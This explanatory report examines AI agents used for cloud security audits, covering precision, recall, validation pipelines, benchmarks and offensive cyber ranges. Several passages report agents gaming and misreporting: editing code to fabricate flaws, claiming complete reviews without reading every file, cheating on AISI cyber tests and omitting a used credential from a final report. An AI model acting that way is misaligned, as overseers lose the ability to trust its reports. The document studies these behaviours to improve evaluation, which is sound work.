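An auditor can easily miss a control that protects against a risky setting, because the control may be configured somewhere else. AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon S3* describes a policy that blocks public access to storage buckets (containers for files) in every account an organisation owns. New accounts inherit it automatically. An auditor who reads only one bucket's settings could report a leak that this policy prevents.

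For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, where staff watch for signs of attack. The staff used "false alarm" for an alarm with no security event behind it. They used "benign trigger" for a correct alarm that the organisation has good reason to ignore, such as one about an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. Most of the alarms they called false positives were benign triggers.

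The interviews were about alarms raised by activity, but the distinction is also useful for audits. A vendor can fix a badly written rule for all its customers at once, but that fix doesn't prevent benign triggers.

### Precision and severity

Precision is the share of an audit's findings that are real weaknesses. If an audit reports 50 findings and 40 are real, its precision is 80%. A weakness's severity depends on how easily an attacker could use it and how much harm would follow. An audit could have perfect precision and still report only trivial problems.

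Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports how many of a model's findings were real and how many were serious. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of 493 real flaws, about three times the number of false findings.

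Precision also depends on which findings reviewers count as real. A reviewer who accepts any departure from good practice will report higher precision than one who accepts only weaknesses an attacker could use today, so precision figures from different audits are often not comparable.

### Two controlled studies of false alerts

*Precision over Noise* (2025), by Dikshant and Geetika Verma, examined alerts about public storage buckets. The researchers built a test environment with more than 1,000 buckets and ran a commercial scanner's default rules on it. They checked the alerts by hand and judged more than 80% to be false. Some of the false alerts concerned old access settings that no longer had any effect, and others buckets that a separate policy kept private.

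Dikshant and Verma then replaced more than 20 default rules with one that fires only when several signs of risk occur together, such as public access and a label marking the data as sensitive. Precision rose from about 20% to 100% without AI. However, they had adjusted the rule through repeated testing and labelled the alerts themselves, so another organisation should not expect 100%. The rule could also miss a public bucket of payroll files if nobody had labelled them as sensitive.

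In *Alert or Noise?*, Dikshant and Verma (2025) used active probes, which are small automated tests of whether a reported weakness can be exploited. If a bucket looked public, a probe tried to read it without logging in, and if a port looked open, a probe checked whether a service answered. Out of 3,500 alerts, false positives fell from 2,940 to 180, which the paper reports as an average reduction of 93%.

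Precision after probing was 67%, so a third of the remaining alerts were still false. Recall was 91%, so the probes wrongly dismissed about one in 11 real weaknesses, although the paper states that they dismissed nothing exploitable. One of its tables also implies 560 real weaknesses while another implies about 395, so the results are only approximate.

Dikshant and Verma created the misconfigurations in both experiments, so their choices partly determined how many alerts were false. Their results show that context and testing can remove many false alerts, but not what share of alerts is false in a typical company. They caution that probes are less effective against privilege escalation and lateral movement, which can take several steps.

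### Regrading 9,967 findings in production

In an October 2026 paper, Goldberg and Engelberg tested their agent on 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had graded high in eight production environments, mostly on AWS. The agent investigated each finding and changed the grade where the evidence supported it. It lowered 58.5% of the grades, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. Both researchers work for Sola Security, whose system they tested.

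They analysed the reasons for the 4,772 changed grades where a query to the cloud provider could in principle check the deciding fact.

| Deciding fact | Share of verdicts | Usual effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is abandoned or attached to nothing | 32.3% | Lower |
| The internet cannot reach it | 25.4% | Lower |
| It is exposed to the public in practice | 19.4% | Raise |
| No live service runs behind it | 12.4% | Lower |
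| It admits traffic only from specific sources | 7.5% | Lower |
| A block on the whole account neutralises the problem | 3.0% | Lower |

About two-thirds of these findings ended up rated medium severity and a fifth critical. The rest were rated low or "informational" (no repair needed).

The agent counts a fact as evidence only if it observed the fact in the data and the fact affects how an attacker would exploit the weakness. Encrypting stored files doesn't make a public bucket safer, for example, because anyone allowed to read the bucket receives the files decrypted. An empty search result doesn't count as evidence of safety, because the relevant data may never have been collected. If the organisation claims that a firewall protects a service, the agent checks the claim. If the agent runs out of budget before reaching a conclusion, the grade stays the same.

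The agent can lower a finding's grade if it has observed one fact that reduces the danger. To raise the grade, it needs evidence that the weakness is worse than usual in this environment, and it must also check that no firewall or other likely control would block the attack. An attack works only if every step is possible, so one blocked step may be enough to justify a lower grade, while a higher grade implies that nothing blocks the attack.

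The easier standard for lowering a grade is risky, though, because wrongly lowering one may leave an intruder a way in, while wrongly raising one wastes some of an engineer's time. Even a single reassuring fact can be hard to establish. To conclude that the internet cannot reach a resource, for example, the agent has to rule out every route.

The agent lowered the firewall rule described earlier from high to medium severity because the rule served only internal load balancers. It kept the rule at medium because someone inside the network could still use the port. To lower the grade further, the agent would need a fact that removed the danger completely.

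Suppose the same rule instead protected a server with a public address, and another security product had reported a critical vulnerability in the service running there. The agent would look for a firewall or a list of permitted addresses in front of the server. If it found neither, it would raise the grade to critical.

For 62 of 138 scanner rules, the agent lowered the grades of some findings and raised those of others. For 57 of those rules, it did both within a single environment. A company therefore couldn't solve the problem by changing each rule's default grade.

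### What the live check confirmed

The agent relied on a stored map of each company's resources, which could have been wrong or out of date. Goldberg and Engelberg therefore queried the cloud provider directly to check the facts that the agent's decisions depended on. For example, if the agent had lowered a grade because a load balancer was internal, they looked up whether it really was.

The queries confirmed the deciding fact for 99.4% of the findings they could settle. All 24 contradictions came from three resources. If every finding the queries could not settle counts as wrong, the share falls to 81.8%. The check covered five types of resource and findings from only one of the two platforms. It left out 2,471 other changed grades that depended mainly on facts held in other products and policies.

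An agent can get a fact right and still grade the finding wrongly. If the load balancers are all internal but thousands of contractors can use the internal network, a grade of medium may be too low. Goldberg and Engelberg also did not measure how often the agent missed an important fact. An agent could correctly observe that one route was closed and overlook another that was open.

The study also had no records of attacks on these systems, so it could not test whether intruders were more likely to exploit the findings that the agent had raised. It started only with findings graded high, so it does not show how many medium or low findings deserved a higher grade. The results are good evidence that fixed grades often ignore relevant facts, but weaker evidence that the new grades are right.

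### Four ways to validate a finding

Models create extra work for reviewers because they tend to report too much. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes tests on more than 50 of the company's repositories. Models asked to find bugs reported them whether or not the code had any, often hedged with words like "possibly" or "in theory". False positives were more common in languages such as C and C++, where programs manage memory directly.

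An organisation can validate these reports in several ways, each of which establishes something different.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | Whether the explanation fits the code and other records | It may repeat the first model's mistake or lack the same facts |
| A live check | Whether a resource is exposed now | It covers only the routes it tests |
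| A proof of concept | Whether an attack works in a test | The test may be unrealistic, and some real flaws are hard to demonstrate |
| An expert | Whether the weakness matters to this organisation | Review is slow, and experts make mistakes |

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines most of these methods. One agent searches for a flaw, and a separate agent, which cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove it. Cloudflare found that this worked much better than telling one agent to be careful. One of the UK government teams similarly had agents challenge each other's findings.

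A different model then examines the remaining findings. It searches Cloudflare's documents, tickets and configuration to work out whether anyone could reach each flaw in production. Cloudflare gets better answers when it asks separately whether the code has a flaw and whether an attacker can reach it.

Asking a second model to disprove a finding is different from asking it to search independently. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study by the security vendor Contrast Security. If tools overlap so little, a company that kept only the findings reported by two of them would discard almost everything, including real flaws that only one tool had found. With Cloudflare's method, a flaw that only one model noticed can be kept.

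Cloudflare also requires a proof of concept, written as a test that runs on the unmodified code, because agents had sometimes edited the code to make their attack work and then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that proved something obvious, such as that a command for running programs can run programs, so an agent must also state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. Ordinary software, not a model, checks that the files named in the report exist.

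Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof of concept as fake. This keeps the list of findings short but could exclude real flaws that an agent lacks the equipment to demonstrate. Its agents can request missing tools, files or test machines, and they made 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories. One asked for a machine running FreeBSD, a less common operating system, to finish confirming an attack.

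By June 2026, Cloudflare's discovery system had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that concerned the wrong repository or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for its engineers. These figures don't give the pipeline's precision, which depends on how many of the 7,245 the engineers judged to be real.

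Okta, which provides login systems for businesses, relied more on its own staff. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, Guillardoy and Nickels describe running four pipelines on hundreds of repositories, each with two models, GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview. Okta accepted that this would produce duplicates and more false positives. Agents sorted many of the results, and people then verified the agents' verdicts. Only people assessed findings that might qualify for a CVE record.

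Okta's models regularly overrated severity, as AISI's had in its source-code review. A model might, for instance, rate a flaw as if the code were reachable from the internet when Okta had not configured it that way. Some false positives were still useful because they pointed to a suspicious part of the code, and an expert who directed the agent to look further sometimes found a real flaw nearby. Okta recorded every session so that an expert could return to an interesting moment and continue from there.

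This took product security engineers many weeks. Guillardoy and Nickels conclude that people and agents got the best results by working together, but they give no counts of findings or errors, so nobody can compare Okta's precision with Cloudflare's.

Expert judgement is also imperfect. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases, a rough estimate given the small sample, but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. Correct justifications matter for audits because an engineer accepting or dismissing a finding needs to know which fact the decision depends on, so that someone can re-examine the finding if that fact changes.

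### From finding to repair

Models have made it much cheaper to find possible flaws than to check them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Contrast sells security products, so it benefits from making the problem look large, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of repairs.

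Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports after receiving many that AI had invented. Later reports were much better, but there were many of them. Stenberg says each takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Once he has confirmed a vulnerability, fixing it is usually quick. AI models find real bugs but are still weak at judging whether a bug affects security.

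Other open-source projects have the same problem. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in March that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some were now receiving hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about their submissions (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

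Maintainers can take a long time to act on even good reports. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public tally for flaws of every severity as 1,596 reported and 97 fixed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic had released too little detail. Anthropic answered part of this in its own update, pointing out that most of the 90-day disclosure periods had not ended and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

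After five months, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, still counted only 202 confirmed repairs, or 0.8% of everything the project had found. That percentage makes maintainers look slower than they were, since only 9.8% of the findings had reached them. But even among those, fewer than one in ten had a confirmed repair.

Sending fewer, better reports may help. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Another approach is to include a repair. The security firm Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Projects have accepted repairs for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 await a decision. Anthropic now offers maintainers a free scanner that proposes repairs along with its reports (Gooding, 2026,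 *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

Someone still has to check those repairs. In the podcast *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet discusses research he co-authored on how often AI-written repairs succeed. Cloudflare found that a few repairs fixed the original bug but broke something else that depended on the same code. Its system now runs a test that must fail before the repair and pass afterwards, and a person must approve every change.

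An organisation that audits its own cloud can often act faster than an open-source project, because it controls its settings and employs the people who can change them. Anthropic gave this as a main reason business customers had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks of receiving its scanning tool. But a cloud also runs a lot of outside software, and the organisation usually has to wait for someone else to fix flaws in that software.

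Repairs also take time to install safely. For a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, Cloudflare's system takes roughly 14 hours to find and check about 80 bugs and draft repairs for them. About ten of the 80 bugs are serious enough to fix first, and those repairs reach production in five days. Cloudflare installs the other repairs gradually over 15 to 20 days, because installing 80 changes at once could break the service.

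## What the audits miss

An organisation can check and repair only the weaknesses an audit reports. Determining how many the audit missed is much harder.

### Why nobody knows the recall of a real audit

Recall is the share of the weaknesses actually present that an audit finds:

recall = real weaknesses found ÷ all real weaknesses present

Reviewers can count the real weaknesses an audit found by removing the false positives from its findings. To count the ones it missed, they would need a complete list of the system's weaknesses, which nobody has for a real system.

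To measure what an audit misses, researchers plant flaws in a test system or use old flaws that people have since discovered. Suppose an engineer plants 20 misconfigurations in a copy of a company's cloud. An agent reports 25 findings, of which 14 are planted flaws, six are real flaws that nobody planted and five are false positives. Its recall on the planted flaws is 14 out of 20, or 70%. But the copy also had flaws of its own, and nobody knows how many. If there were 20, including the six the agent found, then the agent found 20 of 40 real flaws, and its true recall was 50%.

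*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests models as auditors of other agents' financial work. Its first answer key left out a real defect, so models lost marks for reporting it. Even after the researchers corrected the key, the presence of a second defect made models less likely to report the first. In trading tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's recall of the original defect fell from 93% to 30%. If cloud audits work the same way, a test with one flaw per system will overstate how well a model does on a system with many.

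Some of the most recent recall figures come from tests on program code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 past vulnerabilities in widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Agents received the code change behind each vulnerability and the surrounding code, but no description of the flaw, and got credit only if they explained the cause correctly. Grok 4.6 found 207 (78.1%), GPT-6 Sol found 202 and Claude Opus 5.5 found 196. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 86 (32.5%). People had already discovered all 265 flaws, so recall may be lower for flaws that are still undiscovered.

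Without an answer key, researchers can compare audits with each other. Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, put 28 questions about a real company's AWS systems to three tools. They pooled everything the tools reported, weighted each fact by its importance to security, and measured each tool's share of the pool. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, covered 34% and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, covered 28%. A product from Sola Security, where the researchers work, covered 55%. The pool left out any weakness that all three tools missed, so these shares could be well above the tools' true coverage.

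### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose 50 of 100 companies have one serious flaw each, and an audit finds such flaws 70% of the time without raising false alarms. It will find 35 of the 50 flaws and give clean reports to the other 65 companies. Of those 65, 15 still have a serious flaw, so a clean report only lowers a company's chance of having one from 50% to 23%.

If the audit finds only 30% of such flaws, it will give 85 clean reports, and 35 of those companies (41%) will still have a flaw. A clean report looks the same in both cases, so a company that does not know the audit's recall cannot tell which chance applies to it. It can at least ask what the auditor examined, because a clean report does not cover the parts of a system that nobody looked at.

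### What an auditor cannot see

A tenant usually can't inspect the provider's side of the cloud, such as the software beneath a managed database or the machine's firmware. A better model would not help, because it couldn't see this information either. SemiAnalysis therefore interviewed neoclouds and their customers about the provider's side.

Other information is available in principle, but nobody has collected it. The agent's account may not cover every part of the company, or somebody may have switched off the logs that would show who uses a permission. Identities are especially easy to miss. Goldberg and colleagues point out that one person may have different identifiers in the staff directory, the cloud and the company's other software, with no single API that joins them. An agent with only AWS credentials could conclude that a former employee has no access when that person still has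 a working account in another system. The researchers expect coding agents to do worse when a company uses several vendors, but they tested only AWS.

Some rules are never written down. For example, a company may expect that whoever adds a new supplier will never approve payments to that supplier. Without a written rule, an account with both permissions looks normal. A model might still flag the account because many companies have such a rule, but it could not infer that a particular partner should have lost access in June, when its contract ended.

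The code-review test gives some idea of the difficulty. On average, the agents found nearly three in four memory-handling errors but only about half of the logic errors, where a program does the wrong thing without breaking. Breaches of unwritten rules may be harder still to find, because a careful reader could at least work out what should happen in the logic errors from the code and its surroundings. None of the tests in this section planted such a breach, so nobody knows how often models would notice one. An organisation can reduce the problem with little effort by writing down its most important rules and giving them to the agent before the audit.

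### Searches that stop too early

An agent may have access to everything it needs and still look at only a small part of it. Goldberg and colleagues asked Claude Code which roles could read the company's storage buckets. The agent sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets, checked for access policies on four groups of them, found none, and answered that no bucket policies existed, but 65 buckets had a policy that granted read access to anyone. Other settings may have blocked some of that access, but an engineer who believed the answer would have had no reason to check.

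Claude Code did disclose the size of its sample, in a field for caveats below the answer. The researchers saw the same pattern in Codex, but did not count how often it happened. They also cite an experiment in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read them all, and in 80.4% of those runs it claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that skipped files missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

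Asked which buckets were public, Claude Code covered 30% of the pooled findings and Codex 8%. Sola's product covered 73%, but it had the large advantage of querying a map of the company's systems that Sola had built beforehand. The coding agents had to find everything themselves within a limit on turns or time. They might have covered more with a higher limit, or with the security tools and instructions that a real audit team would give them.

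An ordinary script could list the settings of all 5,000 buckets and leave the model to work out which ones matter.

### Searches that follow a false lead

Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* shows how much an agent can depend on where it starts. Wiz and the AI security lab Irregular built ten labs based on real incidents, such as an exposed database, a storage bucket that an outsider could take over and a flaw in how a website tracked logged-in users. Each lab contained a flag, a unique piece of text that an agent could get only by breaking in. After an experienced tester confirmed that every lab was solvable, Wiz and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

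All three models solved the same nine labs when the researchers sent them to one website at a time. When given the whole domain that hosted the labs and asked to find whatever they could, the agents solved fewer labs, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved between websites, tested superficial problems and often left promising leads before investigating them properly. The human tester instead narrowed the search after seeing something interesting.

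The lab that no model solved required searching the public history of several code repositories for leaked credentials. The agents kept attacking the website directly and did not look elsewhere. In another lab, the weakness was a folder left open to the internet. Agents wrote their own lists of likely folder names, and when a list lacked the right one, they turned to much more sophisticated attacks.

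Wiz then tried an agent on a real incident, giving it about five web directories that an earlier scan had found. The agent spent an hour and made about 500 tool calls trying complex attacks on those directories, but none worked. A person repeated the scan with a longer list of names and, in about five minutes, found an exposed management page that still had its default password.

Giving a model a scanner's output as leads, as one of the UK government teams did, saves time but may also stop the model from looking elsewhere. A team could run the model a second time without the leads and compare the results.

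The evidence from these labs is now fairly old, since the models date from 2025 and Wiz says that later ones are more capable. Wiz sells cloud security products and Irregular sells AI security testing, so both gain from interest in the subject. Their account is still useful because it describes how the agents failed, and agents also struggled to cover a large system in the more recent Sola experiment.

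An agent can also look in the right place and misunderstand what it finds. In 68% of the misses in the code-review test, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. Recall fell from about 70% when the cause lay in one file to under 40% when it was spread over five or more. A reviewer who rejects an agent's explanation should therefore still check the surrounding code, as Okta's experts did.

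### Different runs find different flaws

In three of the nine solved labs, agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. At a 30% success rate, a single audit would miss the weakness 70% of the time. If the runs were independent, the chance of finding it at least once would rise to 66% with three runs and 83% with five. Wiz put the cost of a run at around $2, so repeating an audit is often cheap compared with paying someone to read the results.

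Running a different model can also help, but the gains shrink quickly as more are added. In the code-review test, the three leading agents together found about nine in ten of the flaws. All eight agents together found only one more flaw than the top four and missed 23. Yang and colleagues note that far fewer would have been missed if the agents' mistakes were independent, so the models share some blind spots.

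Shared blind spots also make it unreliable to estimate recall by comparing two audits. Suppose one audit finds 30 flaws and another finds 20, including ten that the first had found. If the searches were independent, the first audit's finding half of the second's flaws suggests that it found about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 60. But if some flaws are hard for both models to find, both audits will miss them and the estimated total will be too low.

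Agents may find some of those flaws in a different harness. Yang and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Defending Code security harness. Its recall rose by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost, and it found six flaws that all eight agents had missed in ordinary harnesses. But OpenAI's Codex Security harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the agent more often reported nothing. A model can therefore miss more flaws in a security product than in a general coding tool.

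Upgrading to a newer model usually helps, but the newer model can miss flaws that the older one found. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks across its own and public tests, even though their average scores rose.

### Tests on cloud systems

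Tests with known answers are scarcer for clouds than for code. The best known is the benchmark described in Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, which has 257 challenges based on weaknesses that Wiz's researchers encounter in their work. Only 20 of them require an agent to exploit misconfigurations in AWS, Azure, Google Cloud or Kubernetes. Another 176 concern known types of flaw in source code, 31 involve websites, 19 involve APIs, and the rest test whether agents can discover new memory flaws. Wiz counts the best of an agent's three attempts at each challenge, so the scores overstate how well the agent would do in a single audit.

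At the end of August 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, running in Google's own harness, had the highest cloud score on Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* leaderboard, with eight of the 20 challenges solved (40%). Claude Opus 4.8 solved six, no more than the older Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved none, one or two, depending on the harness. Each challenge is worth five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

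The harness made a larger difference in other categories, where Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* reports that the same model's score could change by more than 40 points from one harness to another. AISI had watched agents exploit a five-step chain in its own cloud, so Wiz's description of cloud exploitation as "still out of reach" for AI agents was too strong even for the models of mid-2026. Wiz's leaderboard did not include any GPT-6 or Claude Fable model, and the agents had no access to the internet or CVE databases, which an auditor would normally have.

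*Pentest Tests* (2026) is a smaller independent test of 22 models on six Kubernetes misconfigurations, with 15 minutes for each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited all six. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored zero because a safety filter or a refusal stopped them before they ran any commands. DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored zero, but it had tried and failed, so its score is the only one of the three zeros that measures skill. The scoring program also credited some false successes, for example when the target text appeared in a model's reasoning and not in the output of a command.

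Academic researchers have built several larger test sets. Goldberg and colleagues cite ITBench, in which agents working in live Kubernetes clusters resolved 25.2% of the compliance and security scenarios. *TAC* (2023) introduces 2,500 generated AWS configurations, each containing a real route to privilege escalation. The configurations average 137 entities and 1,282 permissions, close in size to two from a real start-up. Because every configuration contains a flaw, researchers can use the set to measure recall but not how often a tool flags a safe configuration.

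*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) provides 534 observations from a dedicated AWS research account. Of these, 416 form matched pairs that isolate the effect of what an identity actually does with its permissions. A tool that reads only the policies would miss this behaviour. Both sets concentrate on permissions, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model audits networks, storage or outdated software.

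### How token budgets change a score

An agent that runs out of tokens may stop just before it would have succeeded. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

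Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from one to two million, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model's success rate is still rising when a test ends, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. An audit with a low token limit is most likely to miss long attack chains, so its report should state how many tokens the agent was allowed to use.

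AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and little when feedback is weak or absent. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study of defensive investigations in which doubling the spending limit changed the score by less than one point. An agent trying to break in quickly learns whether a step worked, but one confirming that none of 5,000 buckets is exposed gets no such signal and may stop after 40 with most of its budget unused. Extra tokens will therefore probably help more with finding attack chains than with completing an inventory.

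### How cheating changes a score

Cheating usually inflates scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines it as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the testing software for the answer. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

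These rates are lower bounds, because AISI detected the attempts with another model that may have missed some. They also include attempts that gained the agent nothing. Asking the agent is a poor check, because models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. If a benchmark's makers have not read the transcripts, its scores may be too high.

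*Watching Agents Work* (Koyalwar, 2026) reviews the records of agents attacking 54 test websites for the security company ProjectDiscovery. In half of the successes, the agents did not follow the intended path. Some used a different but genuine attack, while on six websites they got the flag without any attack.

In one run, an agent was already exploiting a database flaw when it found an exposed credential and used that instead. Its final report described an ordinary success and never mentioned the credential. In a real audit, the exposed credential would itself be a serious finding, so reviewers should read the record of the agent's actions as well as its report.

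Flag-based tests can also understate how well a model would do as an auditor. In 46 of the 54 failures Koyalwar examined, the agent had attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. An auditor could still have reported those flaws, although some organisations would have rejected the reports without a working proof of concept.

### Which weaknesses the evidence covers

The table combines these tests with the audits described earlier. "Found" means an AI tool found at least 80% of the weaknesses in one published test with known answers. "Sometimes found" covers lower scores and discoveries in real systems, where the total is unknown. "Untested" means no test or audit reported a separate result, and a dash means the input would not normally reveal the weakness. Each entry gives the best result, often after several attempts, so a single audit may do much worse. In the last row, it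 is unclear how much the language models contributed.

| Weakness | Source code | Configuration files | Live access | Public descriptions added to other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risky setting | – | Found (82 of 86) | Found (6 of 6) | – |
| Every instance of a risky setting in a large cloud | – | Untested | Sometimes found (30% of pooled findings, by a coding agent) | – |
| Flaw in the tenant's own application | Found (81%) | – | Found (9 of 10 labs) | – |
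| Flaw in outside software | Sometimes found (78%) | – | Sometimes found (1 of 15) | Found (about 19 of 22) |
| Chain of several cloud weaknesses | Untested | Untested | Sometimes found (one five-step chain at AISI) | Untested |
| Breach of an unwritten business rule | Untested | Untested | Untested | – |
| Weakness in the provider's design or firmware | Untested | Untested | Sometimes found (several neoclouds) | Sometimes found (outdated firmware) |

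## Whether skill at defensive audits carries over to attack

An agent that reads another user's data during an authorised audit does much of what an intruder would do, but it may still fail against an organisation that has not authorised it, keeps its code private and has staff watching for intruders. Nobody appears to have published a test in which the same models audit and then attack the same defended system, so the evidence comes from simulated networks, a cloud demonstration and a few real incidents.

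### What the two tasks share

Auditors and attackers both have to map a system, recognise its weaknesses and often combine several of them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that clouds suit agents especially well because every action is available through an API and an account can query the cloud to find out which resources exist and what permissions it has. These features help auditors as much as attackers.

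The conditions of the two tasks differ more than the skills.

| | Authorised audit | Uninvited attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Often a working account | Often none, unless the attacker steals or buys one |
| Source code and settings | Available if the owner agrees | Usually hidden, except for open-source software |
| Defenders | Know about the test and may leave it alone | May block the intruder or shut down accounts |
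| Cost of being noticed | None, and an alert can be a useful result | Can end the attack or expose the attacker |
| Success | A list of weaknesses, as complete as possible | One working route to something valuable |
| Work afterwards | Repair every serious weakness | None on the owner's behalf |

Some authorised tests, such as red-team exercises in which people imitate intruders, are closer to an attack. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an exercise in which the agency's team knew nothing about the target's technology at the start and first had to research it from public sources. AISI's cloud agent, by contrast, began with a researcher's account.

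Skill at reviewing private code is of little use to an outsider who can't get the code. Attackers can read the same open-source files as auditors, so skill at reviewing those carries over completely. Skill at probing a live system from an ordinary account carries over partly, because such probing closely resembles what an intruder does after stealing a password, but not how the intruder gets the password.

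An attacker also needs only one route, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a company's cloud has ten routes to its payroll data, and an audit has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The audit then has only a 35% chance of finding all ten, and the company would still have to repair them.

Within a single attack route, however, the defender has the easier job, because blocking any one step closes the route. Unit 42 makes this point about its own demonstration.

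The chances may not be independent either. An intruder who uses the same model as the auditor tends to overlook the same routes, so the audit may have removed most of what that intruder would have found. An intruder with a better model or a larger token budget is more likely to find what the audit missed.

### Results on simulated networks

AISI has tested models on a series of increasingly difficult cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Another range, Cooling Tower, adds operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

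AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test range The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version finished both ranges in May.

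These ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

Zero Energy, which AISI completed later in the year, was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security controls and no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The agents were told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

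| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

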